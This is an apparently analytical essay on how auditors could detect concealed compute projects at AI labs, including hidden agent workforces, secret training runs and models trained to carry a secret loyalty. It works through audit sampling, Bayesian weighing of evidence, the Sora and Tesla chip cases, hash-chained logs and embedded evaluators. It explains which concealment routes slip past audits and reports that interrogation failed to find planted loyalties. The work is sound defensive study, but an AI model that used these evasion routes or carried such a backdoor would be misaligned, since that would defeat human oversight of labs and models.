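| A year of research on the scale of MiniMax or Z.ai | $141–216 million | 71–108 million | 0.28–0.43% |
| One frontier training run | $500 million | 250 million | 1% |

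The price of compute doesn't much affect a concealed project's share of the lab's fleet. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. A project using 10,000 chips would take up 0.26 percent of the fleet at $1.50, because the lab's budget buys more chips at that price, and 0.53 percent at $3. If the project instead has a fixed dollar budget, the price changes how many chips it gets but not its share.

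The size of the lab's fleet matters more. The next table keeps each project's GPU-hours fixed and varies the lab. The smallest fleet is the one Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025, and the largest belongs to a hypothetical future lab.

| Fleet, in H100-equivalents | Altered model | 10,000 chips all year | Frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 615,000 (SpaceXAI, end of 2025) | 0.009% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
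| 1.74 million (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 0.003% | 0.57% | 1.6% |
| 2.85 million ($50 billion at $2 an hour) | 0.002% | 0.35% | 1% |
| 10 million (hypothetical) | 0.0006% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

A secret frontier training run would be much easier to notice at a small lab than at a large one. Altering a model would take only a tiny fraction of the total compute at any lab.

Yearly averages understate how much of a fleet a short project uses while it runs. A training run of 250 million GPU-hours that lasted 120 days would occupy about 87,000 chips, or 3 percent of the $50 billion lab's fleet. Someone who checked the accounts for two weeks of the run would see three times the share shown in the yearly figures. Altering the model over one week would take about 3,000 chips, or 0.1 percent of the fleet.

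### Idle chips, late entries and audit error

A concealed project would show up as a discrepancy in a lab's compute totals only if its compute use were larger than the ordinary errors in those totals.

Idle chips are one source of error. In a hypothetical disclosure, Dean and Larsen put idle compute at 7 percent, counting spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. At the $50 billion lab, that would be 200,000 chips. If the true figure were 6.65 percent, the difference would be 10,000 chips. Real clusters vary by more than this. Meta's two research clusters had utilisation rates of 83 and 85 percent, a gap nobody would find suspicious.

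Growth also creates errors in a lab's chip records. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A fleet growing that fast adds almost 0.4 percent a day. If every new chip were recorded one day late, the records would always be missing about that share of the fleet, which is slightly more than the 10,000 chips running agents.

Poorly labelled experiments could hide even more. Suppose half of the lab's compute goes to research and researchers fail to label 2 percent of that share properly. The poorly labelled experiments would then use 1 percent of the lab's compute, as much as a secret frontier run.

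All these errors come from ordinary carelessness. Dean and Larsen argue that a strong audit, described in a later section, could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to mislead the auditor. If they mean 6 percent of all the company's compute, that is 171,000 chips at the $50 billion lab, or $3 billion a year. They might instead mean 6 percent of the compute used for research that makes models more capable, which is 64 percent of the total in their example. That would be about 110,000 chips, or $1.9 billion a year.

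Either way, the error is larger than every project in the table. It is about four to six times the size of the frontier run, more than ten times the size of the 10,000-chip workforce, and about 2,000 to 3,000 times the size of the altered model. Dean and Larsen write that they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal, so the real error could be larger.

They designed the audit to verify a slowdown rather than to find concealed projects. Companies would slow down by cutting their research on more capable models, perhaps to 15 percent of their compute. If a company claims to have cut that research from 64 percent to 15, an error of 6 percentage points would still leave no doubt that it had slowed down a great deal, but an audit with that error could miss a concealed project entirely.

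Most other work on verification has a similar limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly so that inspectors don't intrude on smaller work. The 10,000-chip workforce and the frontier run fall within this scope, but altering a model doesn't, because it needs thousands of chips for a week at most.

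### Looking at projects instead of totals

If a lab's records list projects one by one, the list is a better place to look than the lab's total. Suppose the $50 billion lab has 1,000 projects, with an average of 2,850 chips each. A concealed project with 10,000 chips would be more than three times the average size and probably near the top of the list. Someone who asked what each of the 100 largest projects was for would probably come across it, however large the error in the total. The frontier run would be among the largest projects of the year, but an altered model would use the equivalent of only 57 chips running all year and might be hundreds of places down the list.

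The reviewer would still need a truthful account of each project's purpose. A hidden workforce recorded as "internal agents" would appear in the list with its compute use measured correctly, and the reviewer might not ask about it further.

An auditor could also pick GPU-hours at random from the year's records and find out exactly what each chip was doing. With 30 checks, the chance of hitting the project at least once is 26 percent for the frontier run, 10 percent for the 10,000-chip workforce and 0.06 percent for the altered model. A 95 percent chance would require about 300 checks for the frontier run, 850 for the workforce and 150,000 for the altered model. An audit team could realistically do a few hundred careful checks a year. These figures assume that the auditor recognises the project on seeing it.

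Some physical checks also work without reliable totals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method that measures the electric current flowing into a GPU and compares it with a reference recording of the declared work. It can flag undeclared training, but it fails if the reference recording is corrupt. Because the method works on individual chips, it doesn't depend on a project's share of the fleet, provided that somebody is measuring the chips the project uses. But it probably couldn't distinguish a training run that instils a secret loyalty from any other training run of the same kind.

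A power meter could expose a concealed project only if the records listed its chips as idle or switched off, because the same chips would draw roughly as much electricity if they were busy with approved work. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents works out at about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a project with 10,000 chips would draw about 11 megawatts, as much as 8,600 average American homes, and the frontier run would draw about 95 megawatts.

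### Whose chips are missing?

Ten thousand diverted chips are hard to find in a lab's total, but they may be very obvious to the team that expected to use them. If the $50 billion lab promised a research team 40,000 chips and delivered only 30,000, the team would lose a quarter of its compute. Its experiments would take longer, and its leader would demand an explanation. OpenAI's superalignment team knew it was short of compute without knowing the company's total.

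A concealed project would also be easier for the staff of a data centre to notice. Ten thousand chips are 0.35 percent of the lab's fleet but would be 10 percent of a 100,000-chip site. The frontier run would probably take up most of that site for four months. Large training runs generally need fast connections between chips, so the network engineers would have to know that somebody was training a very large model.

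When a team complains about losing chips, the date of the loss and the type of chip can help an investigator narrow down which jobs could have received them, though the complaint doesn't show where the chips went. Altering a model wouldn't prompt this kind of complaint, because it might delay other teams' jobs for only a few days, which is routine when teams share chips.

Baker and colleagues treat staff reports as a form of verification largely independent of measurements on chips. Their methods include whistleblower programmes and interviews, which they note are simpler than new hardware and have precedents. How well these work depends on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal they are. The largest projects are therefore easier to detect this way, since a frontier run would probably need more people than altering a model would.

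### When only the model can show it

No realistic improvement in compute accounting would make a $1 million alteration stand out by its size. To detect it, someone would have to examine the altered model, or the data and code used to train it, as Forethought recommends.

Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that questioning a model is a poor way to find a hidden loyalty. They tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the beginning of an answer for it to continue. When the auditor didn't know whom the model favoured, no technique found the loyalty in any of their models, even if the auditor knew the circumstances in which it appeared. When the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most techniques did much worse. An automated auditor that held longer conversations also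 failed to tell the loyal models from normal ones without knowing both the politician and the circumstances.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary ones and had another AI model rate how concerning each conversation was in a random sample of 100. When one in eight conversations was harmful, seven in the sample got the highest rating, and five of those were harmful. When only one in 32 was harmful, three got the highest rating, and one of those was harmful. Even one such find would be enough to start an investigation. But these numbers are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could prepare data that passes the check.

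The researchers didn't test methods that examine a model's internal calculations. They think these may work better, because earlier researchers used simple versions to detect other kinds of hidden behaviour. An examiner at a lab would also have advantages over an outside questioner, such as being able to compare the current model with earlier versions.

Compute accounts could still help an examiner find the right data. In Dean and Larsen's proposed database, the entry for each research job includes its code and datasets. If the database were complete, an examiner could list every job that had changed a released model and inspect its data, even if the job used hardly any compute. But a single missing entry could be enough to hide a change to the model.

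Examining models may not reveal a hidden workforce. If the agents run on the same model that the lab offers its customers, and that model follows instructions, an examiner would find nothing unusual in it. The evidence would be in the records of who used the model, how much, and what they asked it to do. Examining models may also miss secret research, because its main product may be a better training method that nobody has yet applied to a model outside the project. A secret frontier run does produce a new model, but an examiner can't test it without knowing it exists, and would probably learn of it from compute records or from someone who worked on it.

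## When does a gap point to something worse than changed priorities?

Someone who notices a gap between a lab's compute allocations and its stated priorities has to decide how worried to be, usually with little other evidence. For example, a safety team may have received a fraction of the compute its lab promised, or several thousand chips may be running a job that nobody can identify.

### The case for alarm

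Publishing a statement about its values costs a lab almost nothing, but compute is expensive. So when leaders have to choose between keeping a promise and using the chips for something else, their choice is better evidence of what they value than the promise was.

Leaders at any lab who see a public compute commitment broken without penalty could also reasonably conclude that such commitments don't bind them. After OpenAI's superalignment team received far less than the announced 20 percent, researchers resigned, the press criticised the company and senators wrote to it, but published accounts mention no penalty.

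Staff have sometimes made leaders back down. The New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes describes an earlier OpenAI plan to make governments compete to fund the company. Executives raised it with at least one potential donor, but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Brockman says he wasn't serious about the idea. Whether employees still have that much influence matters to anyone worried about a lab's leaders, and a dropped compute pledge is one of the few public tests of it.

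A shortfall in safety compute can be dangerous even if a lab's leaders mean no harm. Safety researchers are among the people who would check a model for secret loyalties, and they can check less with less compute. This makes the lab easier to exploit for anyone who later tries.

### The case for calm

Honest labs often depart from their plans. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had several times stopped projects because something more important was about to work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*. The company shut down many projects that were going well, including its robotics work, to concentrate compute and researchers on GPT-3, an early language model.

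Researchers outside safety also get too little compute. According to *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, OpenAI researchers who didn't work on large language models were often refused compute or given too little to test their ideas. The article seems to be a repost of newspaper reporting, so it deserves some caution. If it's right, a refused request at OpenAI is weak evidence of hostility to safety in particular.

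Leaders can also change their minds quickly. The newsletter Sources pointed out that OpenAI updated the content policies for Sora, its video app, the day before announcing that it was closing the app. Seven weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's most senior executives had said that Sora was "really nailing creation".

Vague pledges make gaps even more common. Readings of the superalignment pledge differed fortyfold in how much compute they required, so OpenAI could keep it on one reading and fall far short on another. A lab that promises a fixed share of its compute for four years is also forecasting research that hasn't happened yet and demand that may double or collapse, so a lab whose allocations always matched its statements would probably have said very little.

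The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about how much more often a gap appears at labs whose leaders are plotting than at other labs.

### Bayes' rule, with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The numbers here are invented to show how it works and are not estimates for any real lab.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labs are hiding a plot, so the prior probability of a plot is 1 percent. Suppose also that 70 percent of the plotting labs and 50 percent of the honest ones leave a declared priority short of compute. Then 7 plotting labs and 495 honest labs have a shortfall. If we know only that a lab has a shortfall, the probability that it is hiding a plot is 7 out of 502, or 1.4 percent, up from 1 percent.

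Now suppose that 30 percent of plotting labs and 1 percent of honest labs have a large block of compute whose purpose no accountable person can name. The other plotting labs use too little compute for anyone to notice, or give it a plausible label. Then 3 plotting labs and about 10 honest ones have such a block, so the probability of a plot at any one of them rises to about 23 percent.

The general formula is:

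probability of a plot, given the evidence = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the prior, a is the share of plotting labs that show the evidence, and b is the share of honest labs that show it. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, a divided by b, which is 1.4 for the shortfall and 30 for the unexplained block. Among plotting labs, a shortfall is more than twice as common as an unexplained block, but it is much weaker evidence because so many honest labs have one too.

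As long as half of all honest labs have shortfalls, the ratio can't go above 2, so even if every plotting lab had a shortfall, finding one would raise the probability of a plot only to 2 percent. Careful plotters might keep their pledges to avoid attention. If only 40 percent of plotting labs had a shortfall, finding one would lower the probability slightly, to 0.8 percent. A shortfall would be more alarming if honest labs usually kept their pledges. If only 10 percent of honest labs had shortfalls, and 70 percent of plotting labs did as before, finding one would raise the probability to 6.6 percent.

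The result for an unexplained block depends much more on the guesses. The table varies the prior and the share of honest labs with such a block, but keeps the share of plotting labs with one at 30 percent. The shortfall column uses the original 70 and 50 percent.

| Prior | Shortfall | Block, 1% of honest labs | Block, 5% of honest labs | Block, 10% of honest labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
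| 1% | 1.4% | 23% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 61% | 24% | 14% |

Nobody knows the right prior, because there are no known cases of such a plot. But careful records can keep the figure for honest labs low, since few jobs will then lack an explanation and one that does will stand out. If AI agents launch most jobs and nobody keeps track of why, that figure could easily rise from 1 percent to 10, and the same discovery would be much weaker evidence of such a plot.

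The figure for honest labs also depends on who is looking. An employee at a lab full of confidential projects will often see code names she doesn't recognise. If that happens at 95 percent of plotting labs and 90 percent of honest ones, seeing one raises the probability that her lab is plotting from 1 percent to less than 1.1 percent. The 23 percent applies only after the people who should know a project's purpose have failed to name it.

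Finding no unexplained block of compute isn't very reassuring. With the original numbers, 70 percent of plotting labs don't have one, so a search that finds none lowers the probability that a lab is plotting only from 1 percent to 0.7 percent.

The calculation so far also leaves out ordinary misconduct, such as an executive using the company's chips to help another business he owns, with no plan to seize power. Suppose that 1 percent of labs are hiding a plot, 4 percent are hiding ordinary misconduct, and 95 percent are honest. If both kinds of wrongdoing produce an unexplained block 30 percent of the time, and honest labs produce one 1 percent of the time, then a lab with an unexplained block has about a 12 percent chance of hiding a plot and a 49 percent chance of hiding ordinary misconduct. Finding a block would justify an investigation, but the explanation would probably not be a plot.

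### What honest leaders can do and plotters can't

The useful signs are common in plots and rare elsewhere. One way to look for them is to ask what honest leaders can easily do that plotters can't.

Honest leaders can nearly always tell someone what a job is for. They may have good reasons not to tell the engineer who asks, but the head of research, the head of security or a board member should be able to explain it and point to files that match. Leaders hiding a plot have to refuse or lie, and a reviewer can check a lie. Still, a board member's ignorance doesn't prove there is a plot. According to the New Yorker article, Altman once briefed OpenAI's board for hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. A board member learned of it when an employee took her aside.

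Honest leaders usually announce a large reallocation, at least to the staff it affects, because they want people to stop the old work and start the new. Plotters can announce that a team is losing chips, but they can't say where the chips are really going. Failing to announce a reallocation is a weaker warning sign than a reallocation with no apparent purpose, because labs keep many ordinary decisions quiet for commercial reasons, and leaders who are breaking a promise may just be embarrassed.

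A big allocation normally needs several people to agree, so a large block of compute that only one executive approved is more worrying, especially if that executive skipped a process that everyone else has to follow. A reviewer should ask the supposed approvers directly whether they agreed. In February 2024, when the press reported Altman's idea for a chip venture costing trillions of dollars, he told staff that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

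Who benefits also matters. If a lab moves compute from safety research to a chatbot, the company gains customers, which is an obvious motive that its leaders can admit to. That motive doesn't explain moving compute to a project overseen only by the person who approved it, or to another company that person owns.

An employee can check for the remaining sign by asking about the gap and seeing how leaders respond. Honest leaders can answer or refer her to someone cleared to investigate, while leaders who are plotting something have a reason to punish her for asking. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company punished someone for asking questions or for leaking, as the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows.

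Bayes' rule lets us multiply the likelihood ratios of these signs only if the signs are independent. Suppose someone finds an unexplained block of compute, which puts the probability of a plot at 23 percent, and the lab then punishes the employee who asks about it. If 40 percent of plotting labs and 10 percent of honest ones would do this, the probability rises to 55 percent. But an honest lab that is secretive is likely to have both unexplained blocks and a habit of punishing questions. If 30 percent of honest labs with unexplained blocks punish questions, the probability rises only to 29 percent. Someone who treats every sign of a secretive culture as independent evidence will soon become too confident that the lab is plotting.

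### OpenAI drops Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora to focus its staff and computing power more narrowly (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The week before, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, had told staff that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other productive uses (Axios, *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, 2026).

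Several executives gave compatible reasons. Altman said OpenAI needed the compute for its next generation of models and the agents they would power, and added, "It's always about compute." Brockman told Kantrowitz that the Sora models were built very differently from the GPT series, and that it was hard to pursue both with limited compute. He said OpenAI was keeping image generation because it ran on the GPT architecture. Brockman's explanation is more useful than a general remark about priorities because people can check whether it fits the projects that survived.

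OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive. Sora was losing about $1 million a day, and its users had fallen from about a million to fewer than 500,000, according to Wallstreetcn's *From Limelight to Abrupt Exit* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI wanted more compute for a model code-named Spud and cancelled plans to train a new video model for ChatGPT.

So OpenAI named the purpose, told staff and the public, and had a business reason it could admit to. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* also gave the closing dates, 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service that developers used. OpenAI treated Disney abruptly, but that isn't a sign of a hidden motive. Many Disney executives had less than an hour's notice, although their company had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Altman says he warned Disney's outgoing and incoming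 chief executives beforehand.

Sora might have looked much more suspicious before it closed. OpenAI has an internal dashboard that tracks each team's compute, and some employees were surprised by how much Sora was getting, according to Wallstreetcn. The team worked separately from the main research group and kept its progress from other departments, and some former employees called it a "company within a company". It used a great deal of compute without making much money or improving the language models, but it was building a video app. Its members reportedly felt neglected and short of resources.

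The public explanation doesn't prove where Sora's compute went. If the whole loss of $1 million a day had gone on chips at $2 an hour, closing Sora would have freed about 21,000 chips, twice as many as the hypothetical hidden workforce of AI agents needed. Nothing suggests that any of these chips were diverted. But a plotter could hide a diversion of chips behind an honest and popular reallocation, and only the lab's compute account could rule that out.

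### Elon Musk and the chips meant for Tesla

Tesla, the carmaker that Elon Musk runs, uses Nvidia chips to train its self-driving software. In June 2024 CNBC reported that Musk had asked Nvidia to send chips reserved for Tesla to two of his other companies, the social network X and the AI developer xAI. Electrek (2024) described the evidence as emails circulating at Nvidia. According to an internal memo from December 2023 that CNBC had seen, Musk was "redirecting 12k of shipped H100 GPUs originally slated for Tesla to X instead". In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June. The swap delayed Tesla's receipt of more than $500 million worth of processors by months, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla to X*.

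Musk didn't deny it. He replied on X that Tesla had nowhere to install the chips, so they would have sat in storage. He added that an extension to Tesla's Texas factory was almost complete and would house 50,000 H100s, Mezha.Media reported.

Senator Elizabeth Warren didn't accept this and, in a letter to the chair of Tesla's board, called the diversion an apparent misappropriation of corporate resources (Warren, 2024). She pointed out that Musk had said in 2023 that Tesla would take Nvidia's hardware as fast as Nvidia could deliver it. In April 2024 he had said Tesla would go from 35,000 Nvidia chips to 85,000 by the end of the year. On those figures, the diverted chips equaled about a third of what Tesla was then using. Warren argued that Musk had put his private company first, exaggerated Tesla's AI plans to please investors, or both.

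Musk's explanation could still be true, because a company can want 50,000 more chips by December and have nowhere to install 12,000 of them in January. Tesla's records of its available space and power in the winter of 2023–24 could probably settle the question, but the published accounts don't include them. *Sen. Elizabeth Warren asks Tesla’s board to probe Elon Musk’s potential conflicts* (Carlson, 2024) reports that Tesla didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter.

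This case looks worse than Sora on several signs. Musk could say what the chips were for, since X was building a cluster, and he responded publicly after CNBC published its story. But the published accounts mention no announcement in the six months before the story and no approval by Tesla's board. The chips went first to private companies he controlled, while Tesla's other shareholders bore the delay. These are signs of a conflict of interest, and they don't require a more sinister explanation.

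Tesla shareholders had already sued in Delaware over Musk's decision to found xAI, in a complaint that also raised the chips. A judge dismissed the case in April 2026 because Tesla's bylaws now require such suits to be brought in Texas, and did not decide whether Musk had done anything wrong (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*, 2026). The investors appealed in May (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026).

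The diversion came to light through Nvidia, the supplier. Tesla's job logs could not have revealed it, because the chips never reached Tesla's machines. Detecting it would have required comparing Tesla's orders with its deliveries or seeing Nvidia's records. A leader who controls more than one company can therefore divert chips before the lab starts tracking their use.

### The cost of a false alarm

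With the example's original numbers, most labs are honest even among those with an unexplained block of compute: about 10 of about 13. Someone who publicly accused the leaders of all 13 would be wrong about more than three-quarters of the labs.

Accusations can do lasting damage. The New Yorker article describes a meeting at OpenAI, recorded in Dario Amodei's notes, at which Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying this. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". The Amodeis and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. They had other serious disagreements with Altman, so the accusation may not have caused the split, but it probably made relations worse.

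Letting every colleague demand an explanation could also harm confidential work, because the details would soon spread. A team testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon has good reasons to keep its methods secret, and so does a team that has found a security flaw it hasn't yet fixed. Competitors would learn a lot from a public list of a lab's largest projects and their purposes.

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how the lab responds. If 1 percent of legitimate projects look unexplained at first each year, the $50 billion lab with 1,000 projects of 2,850 chips each would have ten false alarms a year. A reviewer with clearance who spends two days on each would need 20 working days. If the lab instead stops each project for a week, it wastes about 4.8 million GPU-hours, worth $9.6 million at $2 an hour, and ten teams will resent whoever raised the alarm.

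A reviewer therefore has reason to ask privately about a gap even when a plot is very unlikely, but a public accusation needs much stronger evidence. The reviewer should ask someone who is cleared to know the answer and doesn't report to the project's owner. The reviewer should also copy the logs first, because a plotter who hears about the question can relabel the jobs or delete the files.

Labs also have to protect employees whose suspicions turn out to be wrong. If a lab punishes false alarms, employees will wait to report a concern until they are sure, and no one can be sure from just an unusual compute job and a missing budget.

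## What would make compute accounts trustworthy enough to check?

To find out what an unexplained compute job was for, a reviewer needs records that the job's owner couldn't write, edit or leave incomplete. Such records are hard to arrange when the suspect is the chief executive, because the people who keep them work for the chief executive. So it matters who controls the log, who appoints the auditor, and whether ordinary staff are allowed to read the auditor's findings.

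Dean and Larsen published the most concrete proposal in November 2026. They want AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor to check the figures. They designed the proposal to verify a slowdown, so it would need some changes to help find a concealed project.

### From job logs to a published account

The company starts by logging everything that runs on its chips. Each entry records the GPU-hours, chip type and time, plus details that depend on the work.

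| Type of work | Further details in the entry |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Customers' use of models | Customer's key, model, number of tokens, whether the text feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | User's key, model, number of tokens, any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, number of tokens, the work it monitors |

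The company also keeps transcripts of what people and agents asked the models, except where it has promised not to store them.

If an AI agent starts 500 jobs, the links between entries would let a reviewer trace them all back to the account that was running the agent. But the entries have no field for a job's purpose or for the person who approved it. Anyone looking for concealed projects would want both, because people hiding a project would have to falsify them.

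The company converts all its chips to one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and publishes the conversion ratios. Otherwise a team with old, slow chips, as OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly had, would look better supplied than it is.

Next, AI systems and people sort the entries into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't. Dean and Larsen's first category includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any internal use of models that supports these, even if the work also makes models safer. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.

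The results might look like the middle column of this table, which uses Dean and Larsen's invented figures. The right-hand column shows the same company after it has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
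| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training counts towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent before the slowdown and 20 percent after it. Other research takes about 6 percent of research compute in the middle column. That happens to match the share Anthropic reported for safety work in July, although the two definitions differ.

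The company would publish these figures perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Because the figures would cover every two-week period, the company couldn't save its safety jobs for a single measured week.

A third party then verifies the disclosure. People can rarely check labs' public claims without such help. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 AI model developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent using just the information released with the claims.

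### What 30 random projects would show

For each disclosure, the company would also randomly pick about 30 projects outside capabilities research, weighted by their compute, and describe them. A project with 10,000 chips would then be 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 100.

Random draws from one category of compute work well if a plotter hides work in a small category. At the lab that spends $50 billion a year, "other research" takes up 4 percent of the compute, or about 114,000 chips. If the hidden workforce of 10,000 chips were recorded there, it would make up almost 9 percent of the category, and 30 draws would have a 94 percent chance of hitting it at least once. If the plotter instead used 500,000 GPU-hours over two weeks to alter a model, the same number of draws would have about a one in three chance of hitting that work.

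But a plotter could record the same work as capabilities research, and then it would never be sampled. Dean and Larsen don't need to sample that category, because a company that wants to look slow has no motive to exaggerate it. Someone looking for concealed projects would have to sample every category. At 30 draws a fortnight, they would need about a year to be fairly sure of finding the hidden workforce, and they would almost certainly miss the altered model.

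Flagging a project is useful only if the auditor then compares its code and data with its stated purpose, instead of relying on the company's description.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their plan would work against a company that was trying to cheat. With additional measures, they expect to hold the error to about 6 percent. They warn that executives could still lie, or that people inside the company could conspire without the leadership knowing. They add that a disclosure duty would probably prompt a good deal of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to avoid publishing something false. A chief executive who was running the concealed project would want to prevent that checking, but the board would still have reason to do it.

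### The supplier's records

Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to establish both that the compute they can see matches the claimed allocation and that there is no other compute they can't see. To rule out unseen compute, the auditor needs a count that didn't come from the lab.

Cloud companies have their own records of the chips they rent out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies should keep records for regulators, much as banks and airlines already do. Cloud companies' bills show how much compute a customer used. Basic technical data about the hardware probably also lets them tell large training runs from inference without reading the customer's code. They can't currently tell what data went into a training run or which tests the lab ran on a model.

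A compute supplier could contradict a lab that recorded a secret frontier training run as customer use. But it couldn't identify a training run that instilled a secret loyalty, or distinguish a hidden workforce of AI agents from real customers, since both use inference. An auditor might do better at detecting the hidden workforce by comparing the compute the lab recorded as customer use with what customers paid, though free users leave no payments to compare.

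The great advantage of a supplier's records is that the lab's chief executive can't edit them. Documents at Nvidia, for example, revealed that Tesla's chips had been redirected. But a cloud company has a commercial reason not to embarrass one of its largest customers, and some have invested in the labs they supply. At Google, which owns its data centres, the supplier and the lab report to the same chief executive. Heim and colleagues want any rules to cover compute that a company provides to itself, so that it can't avoid the rules by calling the use internal.

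A plotter could also rent chips from a supplier the auditor doesn't know about. Dean and Larsen count the use of outside compute among the attacks that worry them most, and suggest that companies explicitly state in each disclosure that they aren't using it. Checking this would require going through the company's payments, which would still miss chips an executive had bought with private money.

Devices attached to the chips could one day provide a count that neither the lab nor the supplier controls. Baker and colleagues describe power sensors and network taps that intercept data passing between chips. They expect that a determined state could get around such devices until researchers make substantial progress. In his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he isn't an expert, writes that the tools still aren't ready to use.

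### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

If plotters control the database, they could relabel a job in seconds when they hear that a reviewer is coming. An old cryptographic method would expose the change.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. A lab could include in every entry of its compute log the hash of the entry before it, and send the latest hash to its auditor, its board and its cloud supplier once a minute. If somebody later changed Heron's purpose from "unassigned" to "data filtering", the hash of that entry and every hash after it would change, and the log would no longer match the hashes that the recipients hold.

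The hashes reveal nothing about the jobs. If the lab sends hashes on a fixed timetable, even when no job has started, they don't reveal how many jobs there were either.

The lab can also prove that one entry belongs to a day's set without revealing the others. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. An auditor can check an entry against that final hash if the lab provides one hash for each level of pairing. For a day with 11,600 jobs, as on Meta's research clusters, the auditor would need 14 hashes to check Heron's entry.

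None of this stops someone from entering a false purpose at the start or leaving a job out. But plotters have to choose their story before they know what a reviewer will ask, and that story then has to fit the code, the data and their colleagues' memories. Leaving a job out also becomes riskier if the lab lets staff look up entries. A researcher could confirm that the log shows her jobs as she submitted them, and a cluster engineer could look for a job he had seen running.

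### Evaluators with desks at the lab

An auditor who visits on set dates sees what the lab has prepared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because some of the worst dangers arise while a lab is using the model internally. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

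Anthropic began the arrangement with a team from METR in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions and that the company cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

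People like this could help a good deal with compute accounts. They can ask a cluster engineer what is running, and logs can't replace that conversation. They are also outside the management chain but already have permission to hear confidential information, so the engineer can tell them about a job like Heron.

The power to redact is a serious weakness, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on evidence it couldn't show. But if METR found an unexplained block of compute, readers might learn only that something important was missing from the report, not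 what it was. Anthropic regards compute information as commercially sensitive, so it could easily redact the details of a compute account too.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses payment from labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Gyges points out that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority.

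The objection about staff numbers seems the weakest here, because a few people with full access can sample a log. The ties are harder to judge from outside, though METR has been willing to publish uncomfortable findings, such as the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. The objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement is very strong when the chief executive is the suspect, since a leader with something to hide could dismiss the evaluators. The dismissal would be a clear warning sign, but it would also end the search.

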